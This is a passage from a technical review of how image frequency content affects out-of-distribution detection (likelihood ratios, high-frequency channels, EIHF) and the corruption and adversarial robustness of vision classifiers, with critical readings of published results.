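$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]$$

which is positive only if the background model also gives the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. Where plain likelihood already works, subtracting the background term can do harm. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a practical difficulty: the user has to find out what the background statistics are and train a separate model of them.

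A related account concerns simplicity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that the simpler an image is, the higher the likelihood that generative models give it. Its authors therefore corrected the likelihood with the length of the image's compressed file:

$$S(x)=-\log p_\theta(x)-L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the length of the compressed image in bits, and a high score marks an image as unfamiliar. A simple image has a high likelihood but also compresses to a short file, so the two effects partly cancel. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats this score as another likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a background model that gives $x$ a probability proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$.

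*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines the layers of models such as Glow. Each layer divides the pixels into two groups, for instance the black and white squares of a chequerboard. It uses one group to predict the other, subtracts the prediction and stretches the remainder. The likelihood rises with the amount of stretching, but the model's final outputs must still fit a bell curve of fixed width. Accurate predictions leave small remainders, which the layer can stretch further. If the typical error halves, the layer can stretch twice as much, which raises the log-likelihood by about one bit for each predicted pixel.

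Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in images of both clothes and digits, so a model trained only on clothing accurately predicted the missing pixels of a digit. This similarity also explains the effects of background and simplicity, because large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict.

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that training for high likelihood can't by itself prevent this. For any model, there is another that gives the training images exactly the same likelihoods and gives any chosen set of other images arbitrarily high ones. The network's design determines which of these models training finds. When they forced the predictions through a narrow layer, so that the network couldn't simply copy neighbouring pixels, a model trained on clothing correctly gave higher likelihoods to clothing than to digits. A similar model trained on faces still gave slightly higher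 likelihoods to house numbers than to faces.

### Fine detail already dominates the likelihood

If neighbouring pixels determine the likelihood, the model already relies heavily on high image frequencies, because the high-pass residual is in effect the error of a crude prediction of each pixel from its neighbours.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) tested almost exactly this quantity in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. They subtracted from each pixel the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, made a histogram of the differences, and used it to give each picture a rough likelihood. Across CIFAR-10 and house-number pictures, the ranking by this likelihood correlated above 0.83 with the ranking by a full Glow model. For versions of Glow trained only on 8-by-8 patches, the correlation with the full model was above 0.95.

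A simplified model shows why fine detail has so much influence. Suppose a model knows only the average power $P_k$ of each Fourier wave in its training images and treats the waves as independent bell curves. For an image with Fourier coefficients $F_k$,

$$-\log p(x)=\tfrac12\sum_k\left(\frac{|F_k|^2}{P_k}+\log P_k\right)+\text{constant}$$

Dividing by $P_k$ gives weak and strong waves equal weight in the sum. In a 32-pixel picture, about 80% of the waves have frequencies above 8 cycles per image, so they supply about 80% of the terms. Most of those terms are small for an image smoother than the training images, so it gets a high likelihood. Squared pixel error, by contrast, depends mostly on the few strong, slow waves.

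Schirrmeister and colleagues also combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. People recognise the picture that supplied the phases, as Oppenheim and Lim showed. Glow's likelihood for the mixture had a correlation above 0.8 with its likelihood for the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with its likelihood for the other picture. The likelihood therefore depends on how much fine detail a picture contains and hardly at all on where its outlines are.

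Other work supports this account. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) proposes that local features are common to all images and dominate the likelihood. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) finds that the features of two models correlate strongly in early layers and less in later ones, and concludes that unfamiliar images are in-distribution in their low-level features but not their semantic ones.

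Schirrmeister and colleagues' remedy is therefore nearly the reverse of Cai and Li's. Glow processes an image at several scales, and its likelihood is the sum of their contributions. Schirrmeister and colleagues kept only the contribution of the last and coarsest scale, a 4 by 4 grid. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.088 to 0.929, and against photographs of scenes and rooms (LSUN) from 0.693 to 0.828. The last scale is computed from the whole picture by many nonlinear steps, so it is not a low-pass copy of the image, but the gain did come from ignoring the part of the likelihood that fine detail dominates.

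### Training with the extra channel

Cai and Li call their method frequency-regularised learning. It has three steps:

1. A program computes the picture's high-pass residual $x_H$.
2. The residual becomes a fourth channel. The generative model trains on the four-channel image $x_F=[x,x_H]$ and has to assign a likelihood to all four channels.
3. At test time the score is $S_F(x)=-\log p_\theta(x_F)-L(x)$, where $L(x)$ is the length of the original picture as a PNG file.

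They expect step 2 to push the model towards outlines and meaning, because it pays a penalty whenever it fails to reproduce the residual. But the residual adds no information, since anyone with the colour picture can compute it. By the rules of probability,

$$\log p(x,x_H)=\log p(x)+\log p(x_H\mid x)$$

and a perfect model would predict $x_H$ from $x$ with near certainty, so the last term would hardly change the score. In an imperfect model, the term measures how badly the model reproduces the fine detail of that picture. A VAE scores each channel separately after rebuilding the image from its code, so it counts the errors in fine detail twice, once in the colours and again in the residual. The extra channel then acts mainly as a change of weights within the score.

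### What the averages contain

Cai and Li trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and tested each against nine unfamiliar datasets. Five of these contain greyscale pictures of digits, characters or clothing, and two are artificial, one of random noise and one of constant images. The table compares the full method to the compression-corrected score without the extra channel, averaged over the five greyscale sets.

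| Unfamiliar images | Glow, without | Glow, with | PixelCNN++, without | PixelCNN++, with | VAE, without | VAE, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.883 | 0.915 | 0.737 | 0.831 | 0.907 | 0.854 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.213 | 0.114 | 0.640 | 0.569 | 0.174 | 0.449 |
| Five greyscale sets | 0.689 | 0.837 | 0.903 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.925 |
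| Constant images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of all nine | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.926 | 0.798 | 0.906 |

The average rises for all three models, but the gains come from a few kinds of image. The five greyscale sets account for more than all of Glow's improvement, and its average over the two sets of colour photographs falls slightly. Random noise accounts for about three quarters of the VAE's gain.

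In the VAE, likelihood alone perfectly recognised random noise as unfamiliar (1.000). Subtracting the PNG length reduced this score to 0.167, because noise compresses badly and its long file makes it look normal. Here the extra channel mostly corrects a problem that the compression term caused. Noise has a great deal of high-frequency energy and no outlines, so the improvement can't come from a better representation of objects.

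LSUN scores drop in the same way but do not recover. With Glow, plain likelihood scored 0.890 and the full method scored 0.114, so the full method rates the LSUN photograph as the more normal one in 89% of pairs. The extra channel raised the LSUN score in the VAE and lowered it in the other two models. Schirrmeister and colleagues also combined a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with PNG length and got 0.836 on LSUN, where Cai and Li got 0.213. The two groups may have prepared the LSUN photographs differently, and shrinking a photograph to 32 pixels can easily add or remove fine detail.

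### A slower rival, and larger pictures

On the VAE, likelihood regret did better than the extra channel, averaging 0.926 against 0.906. It adjusts the model's encoder to fit each test picture and measures how much the likelihood improves. A large improvement suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. Adjusting the encoder is slow, so likelihood regret processed 2.6 pictures a second, compared with 169 for Cai and Li's method. With clothing as the training data, the averages were 0.994 for likelihood regret, 0.976 for the extra channel and 0.819 for compression correction alone.

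Ren and colleagues' ratio scored higher on house numbers than the extra channel in PixelCNN++ (0.949 against 0.831), but averaged only 0.640 over the nine sets.

Cai and Li also trained a VAE on celebrity faces from CelebA, at 128 by 128 pixels, and tested it on photographs of plants and animals, scenes and textures. The extra channel scored 0.984, while likelihood regret fell to 0.877 and took 147 times as long. But plain likelihood scored 0.952, the same as the compression-corrected score. Faces are smoother than most scenes and textures, so this test doesn't pose the problem the method was meant to solve.

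### What the ablations show

To test how much the residual contributes, Cai and Li varied the weight of its term in the VAE's score from 0 to 2, without retraining. At a weight of 1.5, the average AUROC was 0.927, level with that of likelihood regret. At 0, performance dropped to that of the compression-corrected baseline.

Cai and Li take this as evidence that high frequencies are critical. It also suggests that the gain comes from the extra term in the score. The model at weight 0 had still trained with the fourth channel, so if training had taught it to focus on objects, some benefit should have remained. Apparently none did.

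They also replaced the Gaussian residual with other ways to extract fine detail.

| High-frequency channel | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.877 |
| Gaussian residual | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.920 |
| Fourier transform | 0.860 | 0.809 | 0.893 |
| Haar wavelets | 0.894 | 0.826 | 0.905 |

All three worked, and the size of the blur made little difference once it was large enough. No version used a low-frequency, shuffled or zero-filled channel, so the ablations can't separate the effect of high frequencies from the effect of adding a fourth channel.

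### High-frequency input for a classifier

Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, did run such controls. Their method, EIHF, adds a high-frequency channel to a classifier rather than a generative model. The detector measures how far the features that the trained classifier computes for an image lie from those of the training classes, and doesn't use likelihood.

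They began with a test of which frequencies distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. They cut the Fourier plane into rings, kept one ring of each image and passed the result through a classifier's feature extractor. They then measured how far apart the features of the two datasets were with the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(o,o')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,o)]$$

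Here $z$ and $z'$ are features of familiar images, $o$ and $o'$ are features of unfamiliar ones, and $k$ is a similarity that falls with distance. The discrepancy is near zero if images from different datasets are as similar as images from the same dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the low rings gave smaller discrepancies than the middle and high rings under four training methods.

Cheng and colleagues say this doesn't prove that high frequencies cause better detection. The network had never seen images reduced to one ring, and a discrepancy can come from resizing or compression as easily as from what the pictures show. Zeng and colleagues tested three large image collections and found that high frequencies alone were enough to tell which collection most pictures came from.

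EIHF builds the channel by taking the absolute value of a Gaussian residual and rescaling it to a standard deviation of 1 over the training set. The rescaling matters because the residual is normally much weaker than the colours. Cheng and colleagues don't give the width of the blur, so the frequency cutoff is unstated. The rest of the network and its training follow PALM, an existing method that groups each class's features around several prototypes.

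The score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a class centre $\mu_c$ relative to the usual spread $\hat\Sigma$ of the features in each direction:

$$d_c(z)=(z-\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Cheng and colleagues mainly report FPR95, the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. A lower FPR95 is better.

### Gains on CIFAR-100 and losses on Places

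On CIFAR-100, the channel reduced the average FPR95 from 33.41 to 25.73 and raised the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.934.

| Unfamiliar images | PALM, FPR95 | With the channel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.03 | 3.76 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 67.80 | 59.13 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10.58 | 12.86 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 41.56 | 14.14 |
| Textures | 44.06 | 38.78 |
| Average | 33.41 | 25.73 |

One dataset, iSUN, provides about 70% of the improvement, and two of the five got slightly worse.

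These figures come from a single comparison. When Cheng and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, PALM's FPR95 averaged 31.34 with a standard deviation of 3.88, and EIHF's averaged 26.42 with a standard deviation of 0.73. The gain shrinks from 7.7 points to 4.9, and the difference in AUROC almost disappears (0.930 against 0.931). A standard test gives a probability of about 0.16 that chance alone would produce a gap in FPR95 this large. The channel may well help, but three runs aren't enough to establish it. EIHF's results also varied less between runs, which may be a benefit in itself if the pattern holds in more runs.

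The gain also depends on the score used to detect unfamiliar images. With the classifier's highest class probability as the score, FPR95 fell only from 83.97 to 80.90, and AUROC got worse.

On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, results varied much more between datasets.

| Unfamiliar images | PALM, FPR95 | With the channel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 42.37 | 23.83 |
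| Places (scenes) | 41.22 | 52.03 |
| Textures | 17.02 | 1.41 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 32.08 | 22.88 |
| Average | 33.17 | 25.04 |

EIHF had the best average of the methods compared, narrowly ahead of DPL at 26.74, but it had the worst FPR95 of all on Places. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine detail helps with textures and local statistics but not with scenes, which require understanding the whole picture. That doesn't fit their other results well, because SUN also consists of scenes and EIHF was the best method there. On CIFAR-100, EIHF also improved on PALM for Places365.

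### Controls for the fourth channel

A fourth channel might help for reasons unrelated to high frequencies, so Cheng and colleagues tested other content in it. All versions used CIFAR-100, the same training recipe and the Mahalanobis score.

| Content of the fourth channel | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No fourth channel (PALM) | 33.41 | 0.925 |
| Zeros | 54.02 | 0.848 |
| High-frequency residual with its pixels shuffled | 39.54 | 0.900 |
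| Random values | 35.88 | 0.896 |
| Low frequencies | 28.03 | 0.926 |
| High-frequency residual | 25.73 | 0.934 |

The low-frequency channel gives 5.4 of the 7.7 points gained with the high-frequency channel, or about 70%. It is a blurred grey copy of the picture with no fine detail, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on high frequencies. The high-frequency channel's advantage is 2.3 points, which is smaller than the variation between PALM's three runs.

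The result for the channel of zeros is the strangest. The weights connecting that channel to the network multiply zero, so they never affect the output and their gradient is always zero. The network can therefore compute the same functions as the three-channel one. It should score about the same as PALM, apart from variation between random seeds, but it scored more than 20 points worse, over five times the standard deviation of PALM's runs.

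The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the published numbers that Cheng and colleagues don't make. The content of the channel can't explain the gap. Perhaps one training run went badly, or the four-channel code differs from the three-channel code in some other way. If such a large difference can arise without any change in the available information, differences of 2 to 8 points between other rows are weak evidence about what a channel should contain. If the zero channel, not PALM, is the right baseline for the four-channel networks, the low-frequency channel achieves 92% of the gain and random values achieve 64%.

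Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the score histograms of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, and reported 0.940 for the zero channel, 0.349 for PALM and 0.293 for EIHF. The zero-channel figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because two distributions that share 94% of their mass can't give an AUROC above about 0.56, and the table gives 0.848. The overlap pools all the unfamiliar images while the AUROC averages over datasets, which could account for part of the difference. Histogram bins that were too wide could also exaggerate the overlap. Either way, the overlap is weak support for their explanation that EIHF works by separating the scores.

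Comparisons between high-pass filters support the same conclusion. In a separate experiment, the Gaussian residual scored 29.41, compared with 25.73 for the same operation in the main result. Sobel filters, which measure the slope of brightness, scored 31.22. A Laplace filter scored 38.23 and a Fourier high-pass filter 40.07, both worse than PALM with no extra channel. The Laplace filter amplifies the finest detail most strongly, so its poor result suggests that the benefit doesn't come from the finest detail.

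Blurring the residual did less damage than shrinking it to a coarser grid. Shuffling its pixels, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, made the channel worse than having none. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the network uses edges and textures in their proper places, which is plausible. This would be consistent with a benefit from the middle frequencies, which contain the coarser traces of an outline.

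### Unfamiliar datasets and unfamiliar objects

Most of these tests measure whether a model can tell one dataset from another. Datasets differ in colour, smoothness, resizing and compression as well as in their objects, and a detector can score well by using any of these differences. A fairer test of the claim about object outlines would use datasets that contain different objects but are similar in these other respects.

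CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs in different classes. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Neither Cai and Li nor Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on one of these sets against the other.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.088 | 0.517 |
| Corrected by PNG length | 0.754 | 0.573 |
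| Last scale only | 0.929 | 0.600 |
| Ratio to a Glow trained on varied small photographs | 0.939 | 0.668 |
| The same ratio, after training to give those photographs low likelihoods | 0.986 | 0.845 |

The corrections that nearly solve the house-number problem leave detection of CIFAR-100 close to chance. Detection improved greatly only when the model trained on other photographs as examples to reject. Kirichenko and colleagues also improved detection by changing the model's input to features from an object classifier. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers reached 0.73, and it was close to 1 for models trained on faces or house numbers.

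## Does changing a classifier's use of frequencies make it more robust?

A robust classifier still identifies the object correctly when fog, sensor noise or a deliberate attack alters the image. Researchers measure robustness to everyday damage on corrupted copies of standard test sets, such as CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. These two contain 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Training that makes a network more robust to one kind often makes it less robust to another.

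Ford and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy images, and adversarially trained networks, resist noise and many blurs better than ordinary networks do but perform worse on fog and low contrast. Starting from this result, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that image frequency explains much of this trade-off.

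### Building a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network fails when one particular wave covers every picture. For a point $(i,j)$ of the Fourier plane, a program draws the matching wave $U_{i,j}$ and scales it so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. It then changes each test picture $X$ to

$$\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ sets the strength and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The program does this separately for each colour channel, runs the network on the altered pictures, and colours the point $(i,j)$ according to the error rate. Then it moves on to the next wave.

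For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set $v$ to 4. Spread over 1,024 pixels, that is a typical change of 32 brightness levels out of 255, so the stripes are plainly visible. An ordinary network made many mistakes for every wave except those with the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise or on adversarial images handled higher-frequency waves much better than the ordinary network, but the very lowest-frequency waves slightly worse. In a second test, which confined random noise to the few lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

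Every wave in the map has the same strength, although photographs vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones. A low-frequency wave is therefore a small change compared with the differences in shading among ordinary training pictures, which may explain some of the ordinary network's tolerance of such waves.

### Noise training and fog

Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, while photographs have little power at high frequencies, so noise obscures the fine waves first. Suppose a picture's power falls as $1/f^2$ and the noise has a hundredth of the power of the picture's one-cycle wave. The picture's 16-cycle wave then has only 0.39 times the power of the noise. The best linear denoiser would keep 99% of the one-cycle wave and 28% of the 16-cycle wave. A classifier isn't a denoiser, but training on noisy pictures similarly favours the low frequencies, which remain readable.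 Fog and low contrast mostly change those same low frequencies.

Frequency may not be the only reason for the losses at low contrast. Reducing contrast weakens every wave by the same factor, so a network that has learned to ignore faint waves as noise would ignore more of the picture.

The table gives the accuracy of six versions of one network on CIFAR-10 and on a selection of the corruptions.

| Training or input | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Average of 15 corruptions |
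|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise added | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.3% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 89.3% | 83.0% |
| High-pass filter | 93.8% | 88.1% | 78.1% | 53.7% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% | 88.4% | 86.1% |

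Whether noise training helps overall depends on how the results are averaged. It raises average accuracy by more than five percentage points. But the usual summary score, mean corruption error, divides the network's error on each corruption by a reference network's error, here the ordinary network's, and averages the ratios. On fog the error rises from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8, which offsets several large gains on noise. By that score the noise-trained network is only 2% better than the ordinary one, and the adversarially trained network is 8% worse.

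AutoAugment did best, although it was not designed around frequency. It is a mixture of image transformations that a search program selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness operations, which also appear in the test, and it still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions.

Their own attempt to improve robustness by matching a corruption's frequencies failed. They measured the average spectrum of the fog corruption, made random noise with the same spectrum, and trained a network on pictures with this "fog noise". The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on foggy pictures fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their content at low frequencies.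 Fog also has a spatial structure that noise with the same spectrum lacks, because the average strength of each wave doesn't determine what a corruption or a photograph looks like.

### Filtering the picture first

The low-pass network in the table was trained on pictures filtered to remove every wave above 7 cycles per image in either direction, or 0.22 cycles per pixel. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues filtered more severely, keeping only waves up to 22 cycles per image, or 0.1 cycles per pixel. This removes nearly all of the range that people use to recognise objects. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 60.0% on frosted-glass blur but fell from 57.2% to 40.3% on fog. It rose by an average of 1.5 points over 12 corruptions and fell by 5.4 points on clean images.

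The opposite filter, a high-pass filter, raised ImageNet accuracy on fog to 64.6% and on low contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered average accuracy over all corruptions by three points. As defined, the filter removed only one row and one column of the Fourier plane, which hold the average brightness and the waves that run exactly across or down the picture. Şirin and colleagues also recovered some of the accuracy lost to fog by removing the lowest frequencies.

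Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, trained a ResNet-18 with a fixed Gaussian blur in front of it. They varied the width of the blur from 1 to 3 pixels, which lowers the frequency at which the blur halves the amplitude from about 6 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image to about 2. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest at intermediate widths, and the same was true on ImageNet. A blur of 1.5 pixels reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to around 90%, comparable to the other robust networks they studied.

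### Combining two specialists

If training that improves robustness to high-frequency damage reduces robustness to low-frequency damage, and vice versa, combining two differently trained networks might offset the losses. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) averaged the predictions of two such networks. They trained one further on images with noise and blur, for robustness to high-frequency damage, and the other on images with altered contrast, for robustness to low-frequency damage.

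They also gave the first network a penalty on total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring values in a feature map $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\left(|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|\right)$$

The row 4, 0, 4, 0 has a total variation of 12, while the row 4, 4, 0, 0 has a total variation of 4. Penalizing total variation therefore discourages high frequencies in the feature maps. The penalty applies only to the network's first layer, because that layer reads the pixels directly and reacts most erratically to noise.

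All the networks started from AugMix, a method that blends several randomly transformed copies of each training picture. The table gives error rates on ImageNet-100.

| Networks | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| One AugMix network | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| High-frequency specialist alone | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Two AugMix networks | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Two AugMix networks, each also trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
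| Two specialists, without the penalty | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| Two specialists, with the penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

The full method beats a plain pair of networks by 13.2 points on corrupted pictures, but about 10 of those points come from the extra training pictures, which help just as much if both networks see all of them. The penalty adds 2.5 points. Having one network specialize in high frequencies and the other in low frequencies adds only 0.6 points, and loses 0.4 points on clean pictures.

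On the full ImageNet, the pair of specialists had a clean error of 22.7%, against 24.0% for an ordinary pair, and a mean corruption error of 47.9, against 51.9. Saikia and colleagues don't report a pair in which both networks had all the extra training at this scale. The specialists also did better on road photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with an error of 14.5%, against 16.2% for the ordinary pair. The method needs two networks at test time, so it runs at about half the speed of one.

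Saikia and colleagues also found that training on images with altered contrast improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness changes without raising the clean error. Training can therefore improve robustness to low-frequency corruptions. Unlike fog noise, which covered each picture with random patterns, the contrast changes left its content intact.

### Keeping the phases and changing the amplitudes

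Another group of methods draws on classic experiments that swapped the phases and amplitudes of two photographs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, argue that phase carries the structure of objects and that convolutional networks rely too much on amplitude. In their example, a picture with the phases of a revolver and the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle looks like a revolver to people, but the network labels it a jigsaw puzzle.

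Their remedy is to train on such mixtures. For a picture with phases $P_i$ and another with amplitudes $A_j$, the training picture is

$$\hat{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(A_j\,e^{\,iP_i}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and the $i$ in front of $P_i$ is the imaginary unit. The label is that of the picture that supplied the phases. A second version takes the amplitudes from a differently transformed copy of the same picture, and the best results combine the two. On CIFAR-10-C this brought the average error of four networks down from 29.0% to 10.0%, compared with 12.5% for AugMix.

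Chen, Peng and colleagues claim that common corruptions barely affect phase. This is true of lowering the contrast, which multiplies every amplitude except the average brightness by the same factor and leaves the phases unchanged, so a network that relies on phase should be barely affected. But the claim can't hold for the fine waves of a noisy picture, because where a wave is weaker than the noise, the noise determines the phase of the sum.

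*HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) added frequency bands to this scheme. A training image combines the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and keeps the first one's label. The full method also replaces the amplitudes of the low-frequency part with those of a third photograph.

The blur that separates low from high frequencies here is very mild. It covers 3 by 3 pixels with a $\sigma$ of half a pixel, which leaves 57% of the amplitude of even the highest-frequency wave that a row of pixels can show. The photograph that supplies the label therefore keeps most of its fine detail along rows and columns, and the other photograph adds a faint overlay.

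The table compares these methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The corruption scores are errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early network whose score is set at 100.

| Training | Clean error | Fog | Gaussian noise | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 75 | 79 | 80.6 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 67 | 65 | 68.4 |
| Amplitude swaps, as Chen, Peng and colleagues report them | 24.4% | 49 | 55 | 65.0 |
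| Amplitude swaps, as Yucel and colleagues report them | 24.4% | 51 | 62 | 68.9 |
| *HybridAugment++* | 23.7% | 58 | 57 | 67.3 |
| *HybridAugment++*, stronger blur | 25.5% | 63 | 57 | 65.8 |

Amplitude swaps improved accuracy on both fog and noise, which noise training didn't do, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by half a point. However, two reports of the method differ by 3.9 points, and it beats AugMix in the first but is slightly worse in the second. Yucel and colleagues used the published networks of rival methods where they could, which may explain the gap. A difference of a few points between these methods is therefore no larger than the difference between two reports of the same method.

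A stronger blur moves more detail to the other photograph. It improved the corruption score but raised the clean error by 1.8 points. On a second benchmark, the stronger blur did worse than the weaker one, so its advantage depends on which corruptions a test contains. With a Swin transformer, *HybridAugment++* lowered the corruption error from 59.5 to 54.8, but also lowered clean accuracy from 81.2% to 80.6%.

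### Adding single waves during training

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, train networks on images like those used to make heat maps. They add a wave of random frequency and direction to each colour channel, with a random strength that is usually small and occasionally large. Because these striped images have different statistics from ordinary ones, the network normalises the two kinds separately inside its layers. The training loss averages the errors on both.

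Compared with AugMax, which searches for the hardest combination of transformations for each picture, the added waves gave 1.6 points more accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 4.1 points more on corrupted ones. Training took twice the usual amount of computation, while AugMax took eight times the usual amount. *Fourier-based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also adds such waves, within AugMix, and reports that the networks' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A heat map is no longer an independent test of networks trained in this way, because they were trained on the waves it uses.

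Work from 2025 and 2026 treats frequency editing as one technique among several. *D-GAP* (2025) changes images in both frequency space and pixel space, using gradients to guide the changes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists frequency mixing alongside style mixing and the mixing of spatial transformations, but focuses on the parts of a network that corruption disrupts.

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from training on artificially generated images and images redrawn in other styles, without editing frequencies directly. The best network of Yucel and colleagues reached about 92.1%. The extra training images make the comparison uneven, but it provides no evidence that the best results require editing frequencies directly.

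### Adversarial attacks and low frequencies

Unlike fog, an attacker can adapt to a defence. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network contain much more high-frequency energy, relative to photographs, than attacks on an adversarially trained one. They warned against concluding that filtering out high frequencies would stop attacks, because an ordinary network also makes mistakes at lower frequencies, and an attacker can search there instead. This explains why earlier defences based on JPEG compression failed.

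Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that robust networks rely on low frequencies. They began with networks trained to resemble animal vision, including a ResNet-18 trained to represent pictures as similar when the mouse visual cortex does. This training raised the average change needed to fool the network from 1.34 to 3.09 brightness levels out of 255.

To measure which frequencies the network used, Li and colleagues made hybrid pictures from two photographs of different classes. Each hybrid took its frequencies below a sharp cutoff from one photograph and those above it from the other. They moved the cutoff until the network chose the two labels equally often. A lower cutoff at this balance point means that fewer low frequencies are enough to determine the network's choice. The balance point fell from 8.4 cycles per picture to 5.9 on CIFAR-10. A network trained with monkey data showed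 a smaller shift. Li and colleagues point out that neurons in this part of the cortex respond most strongly to about 3 cycles per picture in the mouse experiments and 16 in the monkey experiments.

They next tested published CIFAR-10 networks that other groups had trained to resist attacks or corruptions. All of them had a lower balance point than ordinary networks, and attacks on them contained more low-frequency energy. The link between low frequencies and robustness was weaker on ImageNet, where two adversarially trained networks favoured low frequencies but did worse than an ordinary network on corrupted pictures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' poor accuracy on clean pictures, and suggest that some robust features of larger photographs aren't low-frequency.

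### Attacks through low and middle frequencies

A classifier that relies on low frequencies is also open to attacks on those frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed all frequencies above a cutoff from adversarial images, then raised the cutoff step by step.

Ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were almost equally accurate on attacked and unmodified images when only low frequencies were present. As middle frequencies were added, accuracy on attacked images peaked at about 40% and then fell to zero, so the harm came through the middle and high frequencies. Vision transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images at low frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks were also vulnerable through the low and middle frequencies, though they kept part of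 their accuracy under the full attack.

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that removing the middle and high frequencies can make ordinary convolutional networks less vulnerable to attack. The benefit is limited, since their results peaked at 40%, and the attacks took no account of the filter. An attack designed for the filtered network would concentrate on the frequencies the filter lets through, as Yin and colleagues had warned. The finding about robust networks is more useful because it gives researchers a reason to focus further defensive work on the low and middle frequencies.

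### Brain-guided networks and the question of cause

This leaves open whether a preference for low frequencies makes networks robust or only accompanies robustness. Shao and colleagues tested this by imposing the preference directly. They began with networks whose last hidden layer had been trained to match recordings from one of seven successive regions of the human visual system. Matching later regions made the networks more robust to attacks, but matching random signals or brain responses to the wrong pictures did not.

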